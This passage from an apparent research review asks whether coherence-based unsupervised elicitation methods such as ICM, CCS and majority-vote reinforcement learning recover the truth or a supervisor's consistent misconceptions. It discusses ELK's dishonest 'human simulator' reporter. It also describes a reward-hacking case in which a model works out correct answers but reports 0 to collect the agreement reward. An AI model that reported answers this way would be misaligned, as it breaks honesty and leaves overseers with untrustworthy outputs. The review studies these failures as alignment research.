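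The constraints would favour the truth if the supervisor's correct answers about falling objects outnumbered the mistaken ones. If 150 correct labels contradicted the misconception, instead of ten, a consistent student would have to disagree with either those 150 or the 100 mistaken ones. The constraints in effect push the student towards the majority of the supervisor's answers to related questions, so they can correct a mistake the supervisor makes occasionally but reinforce one it usually makes. The student could also avoid disagreeing with either group by learning an exception, such as "heavy objects fall faster, except on the Moon". That rule matches all 1,000 labels, and only a constraint linking the Moon to the Earth would penalise it.

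This calculation leaves out the student's own knowledge, which could add evidence against the misconception. But pretraining could also help make the misconception more consistent. If thousands of writers share a misconception but fail to apply it in different places, a model that learns what they have in common will have a more consistent version than any one of them.

*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives a precise description of a tidied-up human. This idealised person has a model of the world, with possible states $s$, and updates it perfectly on an observation $\omega$. The answer to a question $q$ is

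$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\ P(s \mid O(s) = \omega)\big),$$

where $O(s)$ is what the person would observe in state $s$. Real people only approximate this, and better training methods might learn the ideal version instead. All the answers come from one probability distribution, so they can obey every law of probability. They are still wrong wherever the person's model of the world is wrong. Nor does a dishonest reporter have to reason like a person at all. As *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out, many other reporters could also give perfect answers during training.

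In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of Christiano and colleagues' two worries about human labels, for an AI that always performs as well as possible on its training objective. If the labels contain learnable mistakes, the AI will simulate the human's answers instead of answering honestly. Even if the labels contain no mistakes, training can still produce a simulator unless the method favours honest AIs over others that perform equally well. A consistency penalty could favour honest AIs, but only if honest answers are more consistent than simulated ones or easier to keep consistent.

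Christiano and colleagues were most excited about a different approach, which looks at why a reporter is consistent. Suppose a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes is usually still there after eleven. A predictor that has learned this must represent the link somehow, perhaps as a strong connection between two neurons. The direct translator's answers are consistent because they reflect that link, while the human simulator's are consistent largely because it searches for explanations that a person would find consistent. Training might be able to favour the first reason over the second, but Christiano and colleagues had no definition of a "reason" that an algorithm could use.

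## The case that coherence selects whatever pretraining makes likely

If the truth and a supervisor's beliefs can both be perfectly consistent, something other than consistency has to decide between them. On a third view, the probabilities assigned by the pretrained model decide. A coherence search returns the set of answers that is easiest for this model to predict as a whole. That set will be the truth or a shared misconception, depending on which pretraining made more probable.

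### A guarantee that covers any consistent answers

In *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) call a model coherent if it gives the same probabilities for inputs that mean the same thing, such as a question and its paraphrase. Their method replaces a model with the nearest coherent one. They prove that if the ideal model is itself coherent, the replacement is at least as close to it as the original was.

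The proof requires very little of the ideal model beyond coherence, so it works equally well for a consistent supervisor who is wrong. Suppose a student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one wording of a question and 0.5 under another. Measured by squared distance, the nearest coherent student answers 0.7 to both. If the truth is "yes" and the supervisor always says "no", the average squared distances are:

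| Student's distance from | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| The supervisor | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The student moves closer to both by the same amount. It ends up nearer the truth only because it started there.

### Coherence as the length of a description

Qiu and colleagues define coherence more broadly, to cover unrelated questions too. Their sequential score, introduced earlier, is the log-probability of the complete set of answers if the model's predictions obey the rules of probability. Language models obey these rules only approximately.

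The negative of this score is a length in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable messages, so a set of answers with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to record and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Maximising coherence therefore means choosing the answers with the shortest description in a code built from the model's predictions.

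The most coherent set of answers need not contain the most probable answer to each question. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a model is asked which sauces someone uses on burgers and fries. It assigns a 30% probability to mayonnaise on both. It assigns 17.5% to each of four other pairs, which combine mustard or something else on the burger with ketchup or something else on the fries. Mayonnaise is therefore the least likely answer for each food alone, at 30% compared with 35% for each alternative. Yet mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, because it takes 1.74 bits to encode and each of the other pairs takes 2.51.

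A coherence search can also favour false beliefs that people tend to hold together. In an invented example, 30% of the people who write about some topic share a doctrine that gets all ten of its central questions wrong. The other 70% answer each question correctly nine times out of ten, and their mistakes are independent. A model that has learned this gives the correct answer to each question a probability of 63%, so choosing the most likely answer to each question separately would get all ten right. But the probability of all ten correct answers together is $0.7 \times 0.9^{10}$, or 24%, compared with 30% for the doctrine, so a coherence search would choose the doctrine. With eight questions or fewer, it would choose the correct answers.

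### What Qiu and colleagues prove

When some correct labels are available, Qiu and colleagues' objective is the accuracy on those labels minus the incoherence penalty given earlier. With $N$ labels and a description length of $b$ bits, the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2b + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The penalty limits how much better a set of answers can do on the labelled questions than on all of them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this limit holds for every possible set of answers at once. For example, if the true answers take 20 bits to describe and $\delta$ is 0.05, then 1,000 correct labels guarantee that the chosen answers are at least 70% accurate, while 100 guarantee only 4%.

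Their main result, Theorem 5.5, concerns which model should supply the description lengths. In simplified form, the guarantee is

$$\text{accuracy} \ \geq\ (\text{terms that don't depend on } P) - c\,\text{KL}(\mathcal{D}\,\|\,P).$$

$P$ is the model's probability distribution over complete sets of answers, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the correct answers come from, and $c$ is positive. The KL divergence measures how badly $P$ predicts samples from $\mathcal{D}$, so the model closest to $\mathcal{D}$ gives the best guarantee. Qiu and colleagues take this to be a pretrained language model, because it has trained on the largest available sample.

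That last step is an assumption about language models, not part of the proof. A pretrained model approximates what people write, which is close to the distribution of correct answers when most writers are right. If most writers share a misconception, a model that fits their text very well may still predict the correct answers poorly.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The theorem concerns a lower bound on accuracy, and a method with the best lower bound can still do worse than others on typical problems. The theorem also assumes that $\log_2(1/\delta)$ is much larger than the description length, so for answers that take 20 bits to describe, $\delta$ would have to be far below one in a million. Qiu and colleagues have not yet compared coherence with other penalties in an experiment.

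The theorem doesn't cover ICM either, because ICM has no labels on the task. Conjecture 5.9 is meant to fill this gap. It states that maximising coherence alone is eventually equivalent to maximising the objective above, provided that the number of unlabelled questions is chosen well. The argument starts from something that Qiu and colleagues do prove, which in its simplest form is an identity in probability. If $A$ is the set of answers and $B$ is the data the model has already trained on, then

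$$\log P(A \mid B) = \log P(A) + \log P(B \mid A) - \log P(B).$$

The last term is fixed, so the most coherent answers are those that are simple in themselves and make the training data likely. The training data therefore acts as the labels. To complete the argument, Qiu and colleagues would need to show that this trade-off matches the one in their objective, where the description length appears under a square root. They assume without proof that total training loss is roughly proportional to the number of errors, and that averages per question stabilise as questions are added.

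Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that a coherence search could settle on a conspiracy theory, and reply that most such theories conflict with the pretraining data and so have long descriptions. They say the search avoids coherent falsehoods if the true answers have a shorter description than the average set of answers drawn from the model. This condition seems too weak for a search that keeps only the best set it finds. If the true answers take 20 bits, the average set takes 100 and a misconception takes 15, the condition is met but the search would still choose the misconception over the truth.

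### Weak labels in place of correct ones

Using a weak supervisor's labels in the objective shows how the objective would trade off fitting those labels against coherence. This is only an illustration, because the accuracy guarantee assumes correct labels.

Suppose the supervisor is right on 80% of questions. Supervisor imitation then fits every weak label, and the truth fits 80% of them. Let the truth take 20 bits to describe, and set $\delta$ to 0.05. With 100 labels, the truth's penalty is

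$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 20 + 1.44 + 4.32}{200}} \approx 0.478,$$

so its score is $0.8 - 0.478 = 0.322$. Imitation starts from a perfect 1, so it loses only if its penalty is above 0.678, which requires a description of more than about 43 bits. The same calculation with more labels gives:

| Weak labels | Penalty for the truth | Score for the truth | Truth wins if imitation takes more than |
|---|---|---|---|
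| 100 | 0.478 | 0.322 | 43 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.151 | 0.649 | 120 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.048 | 0.752 | 611 bits |

Adding labels favours imitation because its advantage in fit stays at 20 percentage points while the penalties shrink, so a given difference in description length matters less.

The kind of error determines whether imitation can stay below these thresholds. If the supervisor's mistakes are random, an imitator has to record which labels are wrong. When 20% are wrong, this takes at least about 0.72 bits per label, or 72 extra bits for 100 labels and 722 for 1,000. The number of extra bits grows faster than the threshold, so consistency favours the truth in both cases.

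A misconception is different because one rule can describe all the mistakes. Suppose that rule adds 30 bits however many questions it affects, bringing the total for imitation to 50. The truth then wins with 100 labels and loses with 1,000, with the switch at about 155. If pretraining has made the misconception so familiar that imitation takes fewer bits than the truth, imitation wins with any number of labels.

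### What makes a false answer probable

How often a claim appears in training and how predictable it is both seem to affect the probability a model assigns to it. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov measured the correct solution's probability as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

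When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters. When a single false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the share was 48.8%, slightly below 50% largely because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The models therefore showed no preference for the truth over an equally common, consistent falsehood. In a related test, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs when false solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, and in 90% when the ratio was 80 to 20.

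The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct. With that rule, the correct solution's share was 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it is still unclear which consistent errors a model will resist.

An earlier version reported that models resist a false rule more strongly when it takes longer to describe. Krestnikov has withdrawn this claim because the effect disappeared once the measure included all possible wrong answers. Making a rule store up to 64 constants instead of one did not raise the correct solution's share. The share fell when the model could learn which false answer to expect, from about 55% to 43% in one model with 474 million parameters, but the correct solution remained more probable than the expected false one.

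This doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues, because their description length depends on what a model has learned to predict, not on how long a rule would be on paper. But it undermines the hope that coherence will favour truth because true theories are simpler. A complicated falsehood can have a short description in Qiu and colleagues' sense if the model has seen it often enough. Krestnikov's models had at most 3 billion parameters and trained on artificial data, so the percentages may not carry over to a production model.

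### Coherence searches in practice

Qiu and colleagues' own experiments include some evidence that coherence leads to truth. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to advanced maths problems and for solutions that were wrong but convincing. A much weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it judged each one separately. But when it was given related solutions together, the probabilities of the honest ones rose more than those of the deceptive ones.

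They argue that being plausible across many related questions amounts to being truthful. However, the test did not require the deceptive solutions to share a mistake. A supervisor who applies the same misconception throughout would produce wrong answers that predict each other.

In another experiment, they ran their search on 100 GSM8K maths problems with a one-billion-parameter chat model. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. In a second set of runs, accuracy on problems outside the search rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%. Some runs collapsed when each round built only on the previous round's answers. The researchers suspect that the search had settled on answers that were coherent but poor. To prevent this, they mixed in predictions based on the starting examples.

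A third experiment shows more directly that a search can settle on something unrelated to accuracy. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as how to cope with losing a job, and then repeatedly rewrote each answer after seeing the others. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones, even though only a quarter of the answers were emotional at the start. The final answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues measured style, not correctness, and chose the setup where the effect was clearest.

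Wen and colleagues tested ICM on pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. This rule is simple and perfectly consistent, but nothing in pretraining connects it with the quality of a poem, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

### Recovering a group's outlook

If pretraining makes many outlooks available, naming a different group should lead the same search to a different coherent set. Mahbub and colleagues tested this with ICM on 180 questions and 13 countries from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. For each country, ICM used a 70-billion-parameter base model to label a set of claims as true or false. A typical claim was that most people in Brazil would answer "Should" when asked whether women should have equal rights with men. The researchers then put those labels in the prompt of the model's chat version and tested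 it on other questions about the same country.

They did the same for Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States (OpinionQA), and for four types of user who prefer different styles of chatbot reply (Persona-Tailoring). The ground-truth labels came from the surveys or from the preferences recorded in the data:

| Dataset | ICM labels in the prompt | Ground-truth labels in the prompt |
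|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | 78.7% | 79.2% |

With no examples in the prompt, the model scored 63.9% on GlobalOpinionQA and 69.5% on OpinionQA. ICM's labels were about as useful as the survey results, although they were wrong on 11% to 28% of the claims, depending on the country. On a fourth dataset, the model wrote its own answers to political questions, and another model rated how well they represented a group. The answers scored 4.29 out of 5 with ICM's labels and 4.44 with ground-truth labels.

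Mahbub and colleagues also tested whether coherence matters when accuracy is held fixed, as Wen and colleagues had done with their own perturbed labels. Mahbub's team changed ICM's labels at random until they had a set that was equally accurate but less coherent. These labels were less useful than ICM's on all four datasets. In the paper's text, they report a difference of roughly eight percentage points on GlobalOpinionQA and describe the less coherent labels as no better than having no examples. Their detailed results show a smaller effect. The less coherent labels averaged 67.0%, about five points below ICM and three points above the model with no examples.

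This is surprising because, in the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, students learned more from labels with random errors than from equally accurate labels with systematic errors. One possible reason for the difference is that fine-tuning on thousands of labels averages out random errors, while a prompt contains too few examples for that. Another is that ICM's errors here came from the model's own picture of a country, which was mostly right, so labels that fitted this picture may have made it easier to recognise.

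The results fit the idea that the search depends on what pretraining provides. Only the largest of six models matched ground-truth labels on GlobalOpinionQA, and ICM's labels made the weakest model worse on three of the four datasets. Accuracy didn't improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and it fell for Brazil. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that pretraining text represents some populations poorly. A handful of human labels helped considerably in the worst case. But sparse text doesn't easily explain why Britain was also among the three countries with the lowest accuracy.

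The study shows that a coherence search can recover the outlook of a named group. The same algorithm and base model produced one set of labels for Democrats and another for Republicans, so coherence did not single out one set of opinions. This result is expected if the search returns whatever is most probable under the model given the prompt.

It doesn't show that coherence prefers a group's outlook to the truth. Each claim stated what most members of a group would answer, so the correct label was by definition the group's view, and there was no separate factual answer to choose instead. The prompt also named the group every time. A weak supervisor's labels usually come without a description of whose views they reflect, so the student must infer from the labels alone whether to report what is true or what the supervisor believes.

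## What produces the gains, and whether they last

The three views differ on what a coherence search selects, but all of them rest on the disputed assumption that coherence makes the resulting labels accurate. A base model may already be able to produce most of the correct answers and lack only an indication of what kind of answer the task calls for, in which case almost any examples would help.

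### Wen and colleagues' ablations

An ablation removes or alters one part of a method to see how much that part contributed. Wen and colleagues' first ablation tested whether base models tolerate noise, in which case any equally accurate labels would work as well as ICM's. They made a second set of labels, as accurate as ICM's but with random errors, and put each set in the prompts of Llama models. ICM's labels always did substantially better. Mahbub and colleagues later found a similar difference with the opinions of countries and political groups.

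Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. That is plausible, but any labels based on the model's predictions would have this advantage, even without a search to make them mutually predictable. A more informative comparison would use equally accurate labels from a simpler method that also relies on the model's predictions.

They next varied the eight starting labels, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TruthfulQA. Random starting labels gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Starting with eight wrong labels caused only a moderate drop. The final labels therefore depend little on the starting ones, and most of the information in them must come from the model.

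The third ablation removed the logical consistency rules, which made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, the search almost always ended by giving every claim the same label, which is right exactly half the time because each comparison appears in both orders. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability matters most and that the rules mainly prevent this kind of failure. They don't report the opposite ablation, which would keep the rules and drop mutual predictability.

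### Simpler methods that nearly match

Shrivastava and colleagues came close to that missing ablation in January 2026. Using the same datasets and similar settings, they tested several ingredients of ICM without the search for mutually predictable labels:

- **Random labels.** The prompt contains a few examples, half labelled "True" and half "False" at random.
- **Bootstrapping.** The first round's examples are predictions the model made without any examples.
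- **Enforced consistency.** For each question, the answer that the model finds most convincing gets the label "True", as do any answers that agree with it. The rest get "False".

They measured how much of the gap each method closed between the untrained model with no examples and the same model with ground-truth labels. The ranges cover the different datasets:

| Method | Labels used in the prompt | Labels used for fine-tuning |
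|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The first result is striking because random labels contain no information about which answers are right. In the fine-tuning column, the model labelled the training claims using its own knowledge, helped only by a prompt with randomly labelled examples. So more than half of the improvement from ground-truth labels seems to come from showing the model the format and the kind of judgement required.

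The ingredients contributed differently on each dataset:

| Dataset | Random labels | Bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | One example comes within 1 point of using correct labels | Adds little |
| GSM8K | Four examples add about 10 points and reach 61%, but correct labels reach 68% | Needs at least two rounds to help much |
| TruthfulQA | Four examples add about 13 points | Each round comes closer to correct labels |
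| Author gender | Worse than no examples | One round matches correct labels |

Enforcing consistency worked well even without examples in the prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues made the model's zero-shot predictions consistent, and fine-tuning on them worked almost as well as fine-tuning on ground-truth labels on Alpaca and GSM8K. On GSM8K, the consistency rule turns separate judgements about candidate solutions into one choice of the most convincing answer, which is an easier task.

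Bootstrapping may indirectly increase mutual predictability, because each new label is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability given the earlier labels. ICM chooses a label the same way before deciding whether to keep it. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge this. This effect does not apply to the consistent predictions made without examples, because the model chose the first set without seeing labels for other questions. TruthfulQA, the dataset most concerned with popular misconceptions, was the only one where consistency alone was not enough, so something like mutual predictability may still have helped there.

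These follow-up experiments left Fabien Roger, who worked on both studies, more sceptical that mutual predictability was "load-bearing".

The gender results also affect how much of the model's lead over human annotators, who scored 60%, can be attributed to the search. Wen and colleagues reported that the base model scored about 65% on this task without examples. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75%, perhaps partly because of differences in the prompt, and about 78% with many correctly labelled examples. If the 75% figure is right, the model was already well ahead of the annotators before the search, and finding coherent labels could add only a few points.

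### Leaked labels, a stray space and failed reruns

Some of the accuracy on TruthfulQA may come from the consistency rule itself, which used the ground-truth labels to sort each question's answers into two groups in advance.

Suppose a question has six answers, and the model is certain and correct about one of them but has a 60% chance of being right about each of the others. If it labels them separately, it gets four right on average. With the rule, the answer it is certain about determines the rest, so it gets all six right.

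The rule also leaks information in a less obvious way. If the answers in a group name four different cities, they can't all be the biggest one. A model that sees all four labelled "True" in its prompt may therefore assign those labels a low probability, even if it knows nothing about the cities. That favours labelling them all "False", which is correct.

The rule applied only to the training labels, so it could raise test accuracy only by improving those labels. In Wen and colleagues' ablation, removing the rule on TruthfulQA made the results only moderately worse, which also suggests that the problem is limited.

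The comparison with the untrained model had a second flaw, because the original prompts ended with a space. Llama models usually process a word together with the space before it, so text that ends in a space is unusual unless a number follows. The model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but when the prompt had an extra space at the end, it produced "1300KM from Spain". Removing the space improved accuracy slightly when the prompt contained no examples, and more when it contained randomly labelled ones. Some of the improvement attributed to ICM may therefore have been recovery from a poor prompt, although ICM's own scores might also have been higher without the space.

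This weakens one of Wen and colleagues' arguments against data contamination, the possibility that a model saw the benchmark's answers during pretraining. They point out that the base models scored close to chance without examples. But a few randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by 10 points or more without revealing any answers, so a score near chance doesn't show that the model hadn't seen the answers. Their other evidence is stronger. For instance, the data used to train the Claude assistant was not in the model's pretraining text.

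Shrivastava and colleagues wanted to rerun ICM with a corrected prompt, but they could not reproduce the original results. They ran the search on 256 Alpaca claims, using the official code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled every claim. On the gender task, it rose to about 65%, then gradually fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

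Stopping the Alpaca search at peak accuracy would have given a good result, but identifying that point requires ground-truth labels. The published curves track accuracy, not ICM's score, so they don't show whether the search failed to find coherent labels or found coherent labels that were wrong. Only the second failure would count against the view that coherence leads to truth.

Wen and colleagues, however, were sceptical of their results at first, so they reran the experiments on several datasets and removed the ground-truth labels from the data file to rule out an accidental leak. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code and a base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. ICM can evidently work, but its success may depend on details that the paper doesn't identify.

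### The same pattern in probes

Research on probes had already produced a similar result. In the original CCS experiments, principal component analysis was almost as accurate as CCS, although it uses no consistency rule and simply finds the main direction of difference within contrast pairs. Farquhar and colleagues later found that the two methods agreed on individual answers more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would.

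Shrivastava and colleagues added a probe based on mutual predictability to this comparison. It did about as well as CCS, and often came close to a probe trained on correct labels. They think it and CCS share an underlying bias towards directions that separate the examples by a wide margin.

So a sophisticated criterion has twice performed about as well as a simpler one. This is probably because truth is already prominent in the models' representations of these benchmarks, so most reasonable methods find it. If so, the benchmarks can't show which method would find the truth when something else is equally prominent.

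### More training data

The simple methods nearly matched fine-tuning on ground-truth labels when there were about 2,000 training claims, but not when there were about 30,000. Shrivastava and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ground-truth labels improved by about 10 percentage points with the larger sets of GSM8K and Alpaca claims. Most of the methods without labels didn't improve, and some fell to about 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

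Their fine-tuning procedure works in rounds. The model labels 512 claims and trains on them, then the updated model labels the next 512. One pass through 2,560 claims takes five rounds, while a pass through 30,000 takes about 59, so mistakes from one round have many more chances to affect the next.

Labelling all the claims once and training on those fixed labels prevented the collapse. But with the smaller sets, fixed labels based on consistent predictions made without examples did significantly worse than regularly updated ones. With the larger sets, fixed labels from the other methods still brought no improvement. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the model learns something new from a large set of correct labels that it can't learn from its own predictions.

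They did not test ICM on the larger sets. Its basic version may be less likely to collapse because the model that assigns the labels never changes, although its earlier labels still influence later ones through the prompt. The scalable version retrains the model after every round, so it is closer to the procedure that collapsed.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Reinforcement learning runs the same kind of loop for much longer. A model answers a question many times, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. With majority-vote rewards, an answer earns the reward if it matches the model's most common answer, so the reward measures consistency and requires no labels.

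In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model this way, sampling 32 answers to each problem. When the model trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, its accuracy on separate tests at first rose as fast as it did with rewards for correct answers. Accuracy peaked at about twice the original model's after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, then fell sharply. The reward jumped as accuracy fell. By then, the model was producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

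In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether better settings would prevent this collapse. They compared five rewards for agreement or confidence and varied the temperature, batch size, number of answers and other settings. Nearly every combination eventually failed. With the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

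The amount of data mattered here too. In runs of 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. Both teams suggest that a model trained on only a few problems can settle on a separate answer to each one and then has little left to learn. With a constant supply of new problems, they suggest, training keeps rewarding any habit that produces agreement across problems.

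Most of these experiments used Qwen models, which can improve on some benchmarks even when the rewards are random. The early gains may therefore overstate how much models learn from agreement. The 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 collapsed by step 40 in He and colleagues' tests.

### How a model becomes consistent and wrong

One way is to become more confident in a mistake it already tends to make. Suppose the model gives its most common answer with probability $p$. He and colleagues show that if each round of training ran to completion, the new probability would be

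$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its previous version. The formula multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ whether or not that answer is right. For example, suppose a wrong answer starts at 40%, the correct answer at 30%, and each round doubles the odds of the wrong one:

| Rounds | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
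|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% |

In practice, each round of training moves the model only part of the way, but in the same direction. When He and colleagues used a reward for confidence to train a model separately on each of 25 problems, its main answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in its existing main answer.

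This problem is more common on harder questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. A weak supervisor is also least likely to notice the mistake on harder questions.

The collapse occurs when a model finds one response that produces agreement on every question. Growing confidence alone can't explain it, because the number of correct majorities would stay the same if every problem kept its original majority answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned such a response on science problems. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same after deriving the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. Because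 every attempt ended in 0, the attempts all agreed and earned the full reward.

The model could still solve the problems, but its reported answers no longer depended on its solutions. In this case the collapse came from what training rewarded, not from a lack of knowledge.

Paraphrases make the shortcut harder to find but don't rule it out, because a model that always answers 0 gives consistent answers however the question is worded. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used the majority answer to a reworded question as the label for the original question, and vice versa. This kept training stable on the MATH dataset but not on a version of DAPO with about 14,000 problems.

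Another of their methods takes the labels from a slowly updated copy of the model. That method stayed stable on both datasets. After training on DAPO, a 4-billion-parameter model scored as follows on GSM8K:

| Source of the reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64.1% |
| Majority vote on a paraphrase | 75.9% |
| Majority vote of a slowly updated copy | 91.9% |
| Correct answers | 85.1% |

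Shafayat and colleagues similarly found that fixed labels from the original model prevented the collapse and reached about the same accuracy as the majority-vote method. Both results suggest that consistency itself is less dangerous than letting the model keep changing the standard it is trained to meet. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor's labels could serve as a fixed standard. They would penalise a student that always answers 0, but not one that adopts the supervisor's misconception.

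### Why wrong labels can still help at first

Accuracy rises even though many of the majority answers are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to training on problems in batches. Each training step combines the changes from hundreds of problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers. Unrelated mistakes push the model in different directions and largely cancel out, while the correct labels push it in a common direction.

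If each reward is flipped at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected update is

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,G,$$

where $G$ is the update from correct labels. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the update is 40% as large but points the same way. When Wilson and colleagues instead flipped 30% by a shared rule, targeting the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, the update no longer pointed in the right direction.

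In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. A similar effect appeared in a training experiment by He and colleagues, who chose 32 problems on which almost all the initial majority answers were wrong. Training on these problems still improved accuracy on other maths tests.

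This account fits the early gains well, but it gives no reason to expect the method to work when the supervisor makes systematic errors. Wilson and colleagues expect it to fail where mistakes are shared, as with widely held misconceptions. The equivalence also holds only for individual updates, and training on correct answers still led to better final results.

### An experiment that would isolate the cause

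Researchers could test whether mutual predictability causes ICM's accuracy by changing only how the algorithm decides which labels to keep. The altered version would still choose each new label from the model's predictions and repair contradictions, but it would accept changes at random, at the same rate as ordinary ICM, regardless of their effect on the score. Because ICM's usual repair step also uses the score, both versions would have to repair contradictions by keeping the label the model is most confident in.

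| Version | Uses the model's predictions | Repairs contradictions | Uses mutual predictability to accept changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapping | Yes | No | No |
| ICM with random acceptance | Yes | Yes | No |
| ICM | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The comparison would need a corrected prompt, consistency rules that don't depend on ground-truth labels and a stopping point chosen in advance. Researchers should repeat it with both 2,000 and 30,000 claims and record the score alongside accuracy. If the last two versions did equally well, optimising mutual predictability would add nothing to bootstrapping and consistency. If accuracy fell while the score kept rising, the search would be making the answers more coherent but less true.

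Every version except the first could start from the same weak labels, which would connect the comparison to weak supervision. In one condition, 20% of the labels would be wrong at random, and in the other, the same number would be wrong because of a shared misconception. To show that the search helps, ICM would have to correct more of the misconception than the version with random acceptance. Correcting the random errors would not be enough, because averaging can do that.

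## What is learned when another feature is more salient than truth

Most standard benchmarks have no obvious feature that an unsupervised method could learn instead of truth. Researchers have therefore added such features to the questions, or chosen datasets that already contain one, to test what the method learns when another feature is more salient than truth and just as consistent.

### Random words

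In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues followed their theorems about the CCS loss with experiments on several language models, mainly Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. The first task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each contrast pair consisted of two copies of one review, one ending with "positive" and the other with "negative". The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the rest.

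Before this change, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means (which sorts the pairs into two clusters), classified the reviews well. Afterwards, all three classified them no better than chance. PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed". CCS gave mixed results across 50 runs that differed only in their random starting values, but many of its probes detected the added word with 100% accuracy.

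It isn't obvious how this could happen, because both halves of a pair end in the same word, and CCS looks for features that differ between the halves. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation. A model may represent combinations of features as well as the features themselves. One such combination is present when a prompt contains either "positive" and "Banana" or "negative" and "Shed":

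| Added word | Score with "positive" | Score with "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 |

The two scores in each row add up to 1 and are fully confident, so both CCS penalties are zero, and the resulting classifier detects which word the researchers added. CCS's usual subtraction of average activations does not remove the combination, because its average score is 0.5 with either answer.

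Laurito and colleagues also show why the most salient of several consistent features tends to win. Take any direction in the activations, and let $x$ and $y$ be the positions of a pair's two halves along it. After the subtraction, both have an average of zero, so

$$\text{Var}(x - y) = E[x^2] + E[y^2] - 2E[xy].$$

The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term increases the total when the two halves have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Suppose the halves of each pair are at 2 and −2 along one direction, in either order, and at 0.5 and −0.5 along another. Both directions are perfectly consistent, but the variance of the difference between the halves is 16 along the first and 1 along the second. PCA chooses the first direction by definition, and CCS training favours it too, which helps explain why the two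 methods often agree.

### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues next tested a more realistic distraction than the stray word "banana". Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers and asked what the model thought. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly at predicting the reviews' actual sentiment. Probes trained on correct labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the model's activations did contain the right answer.

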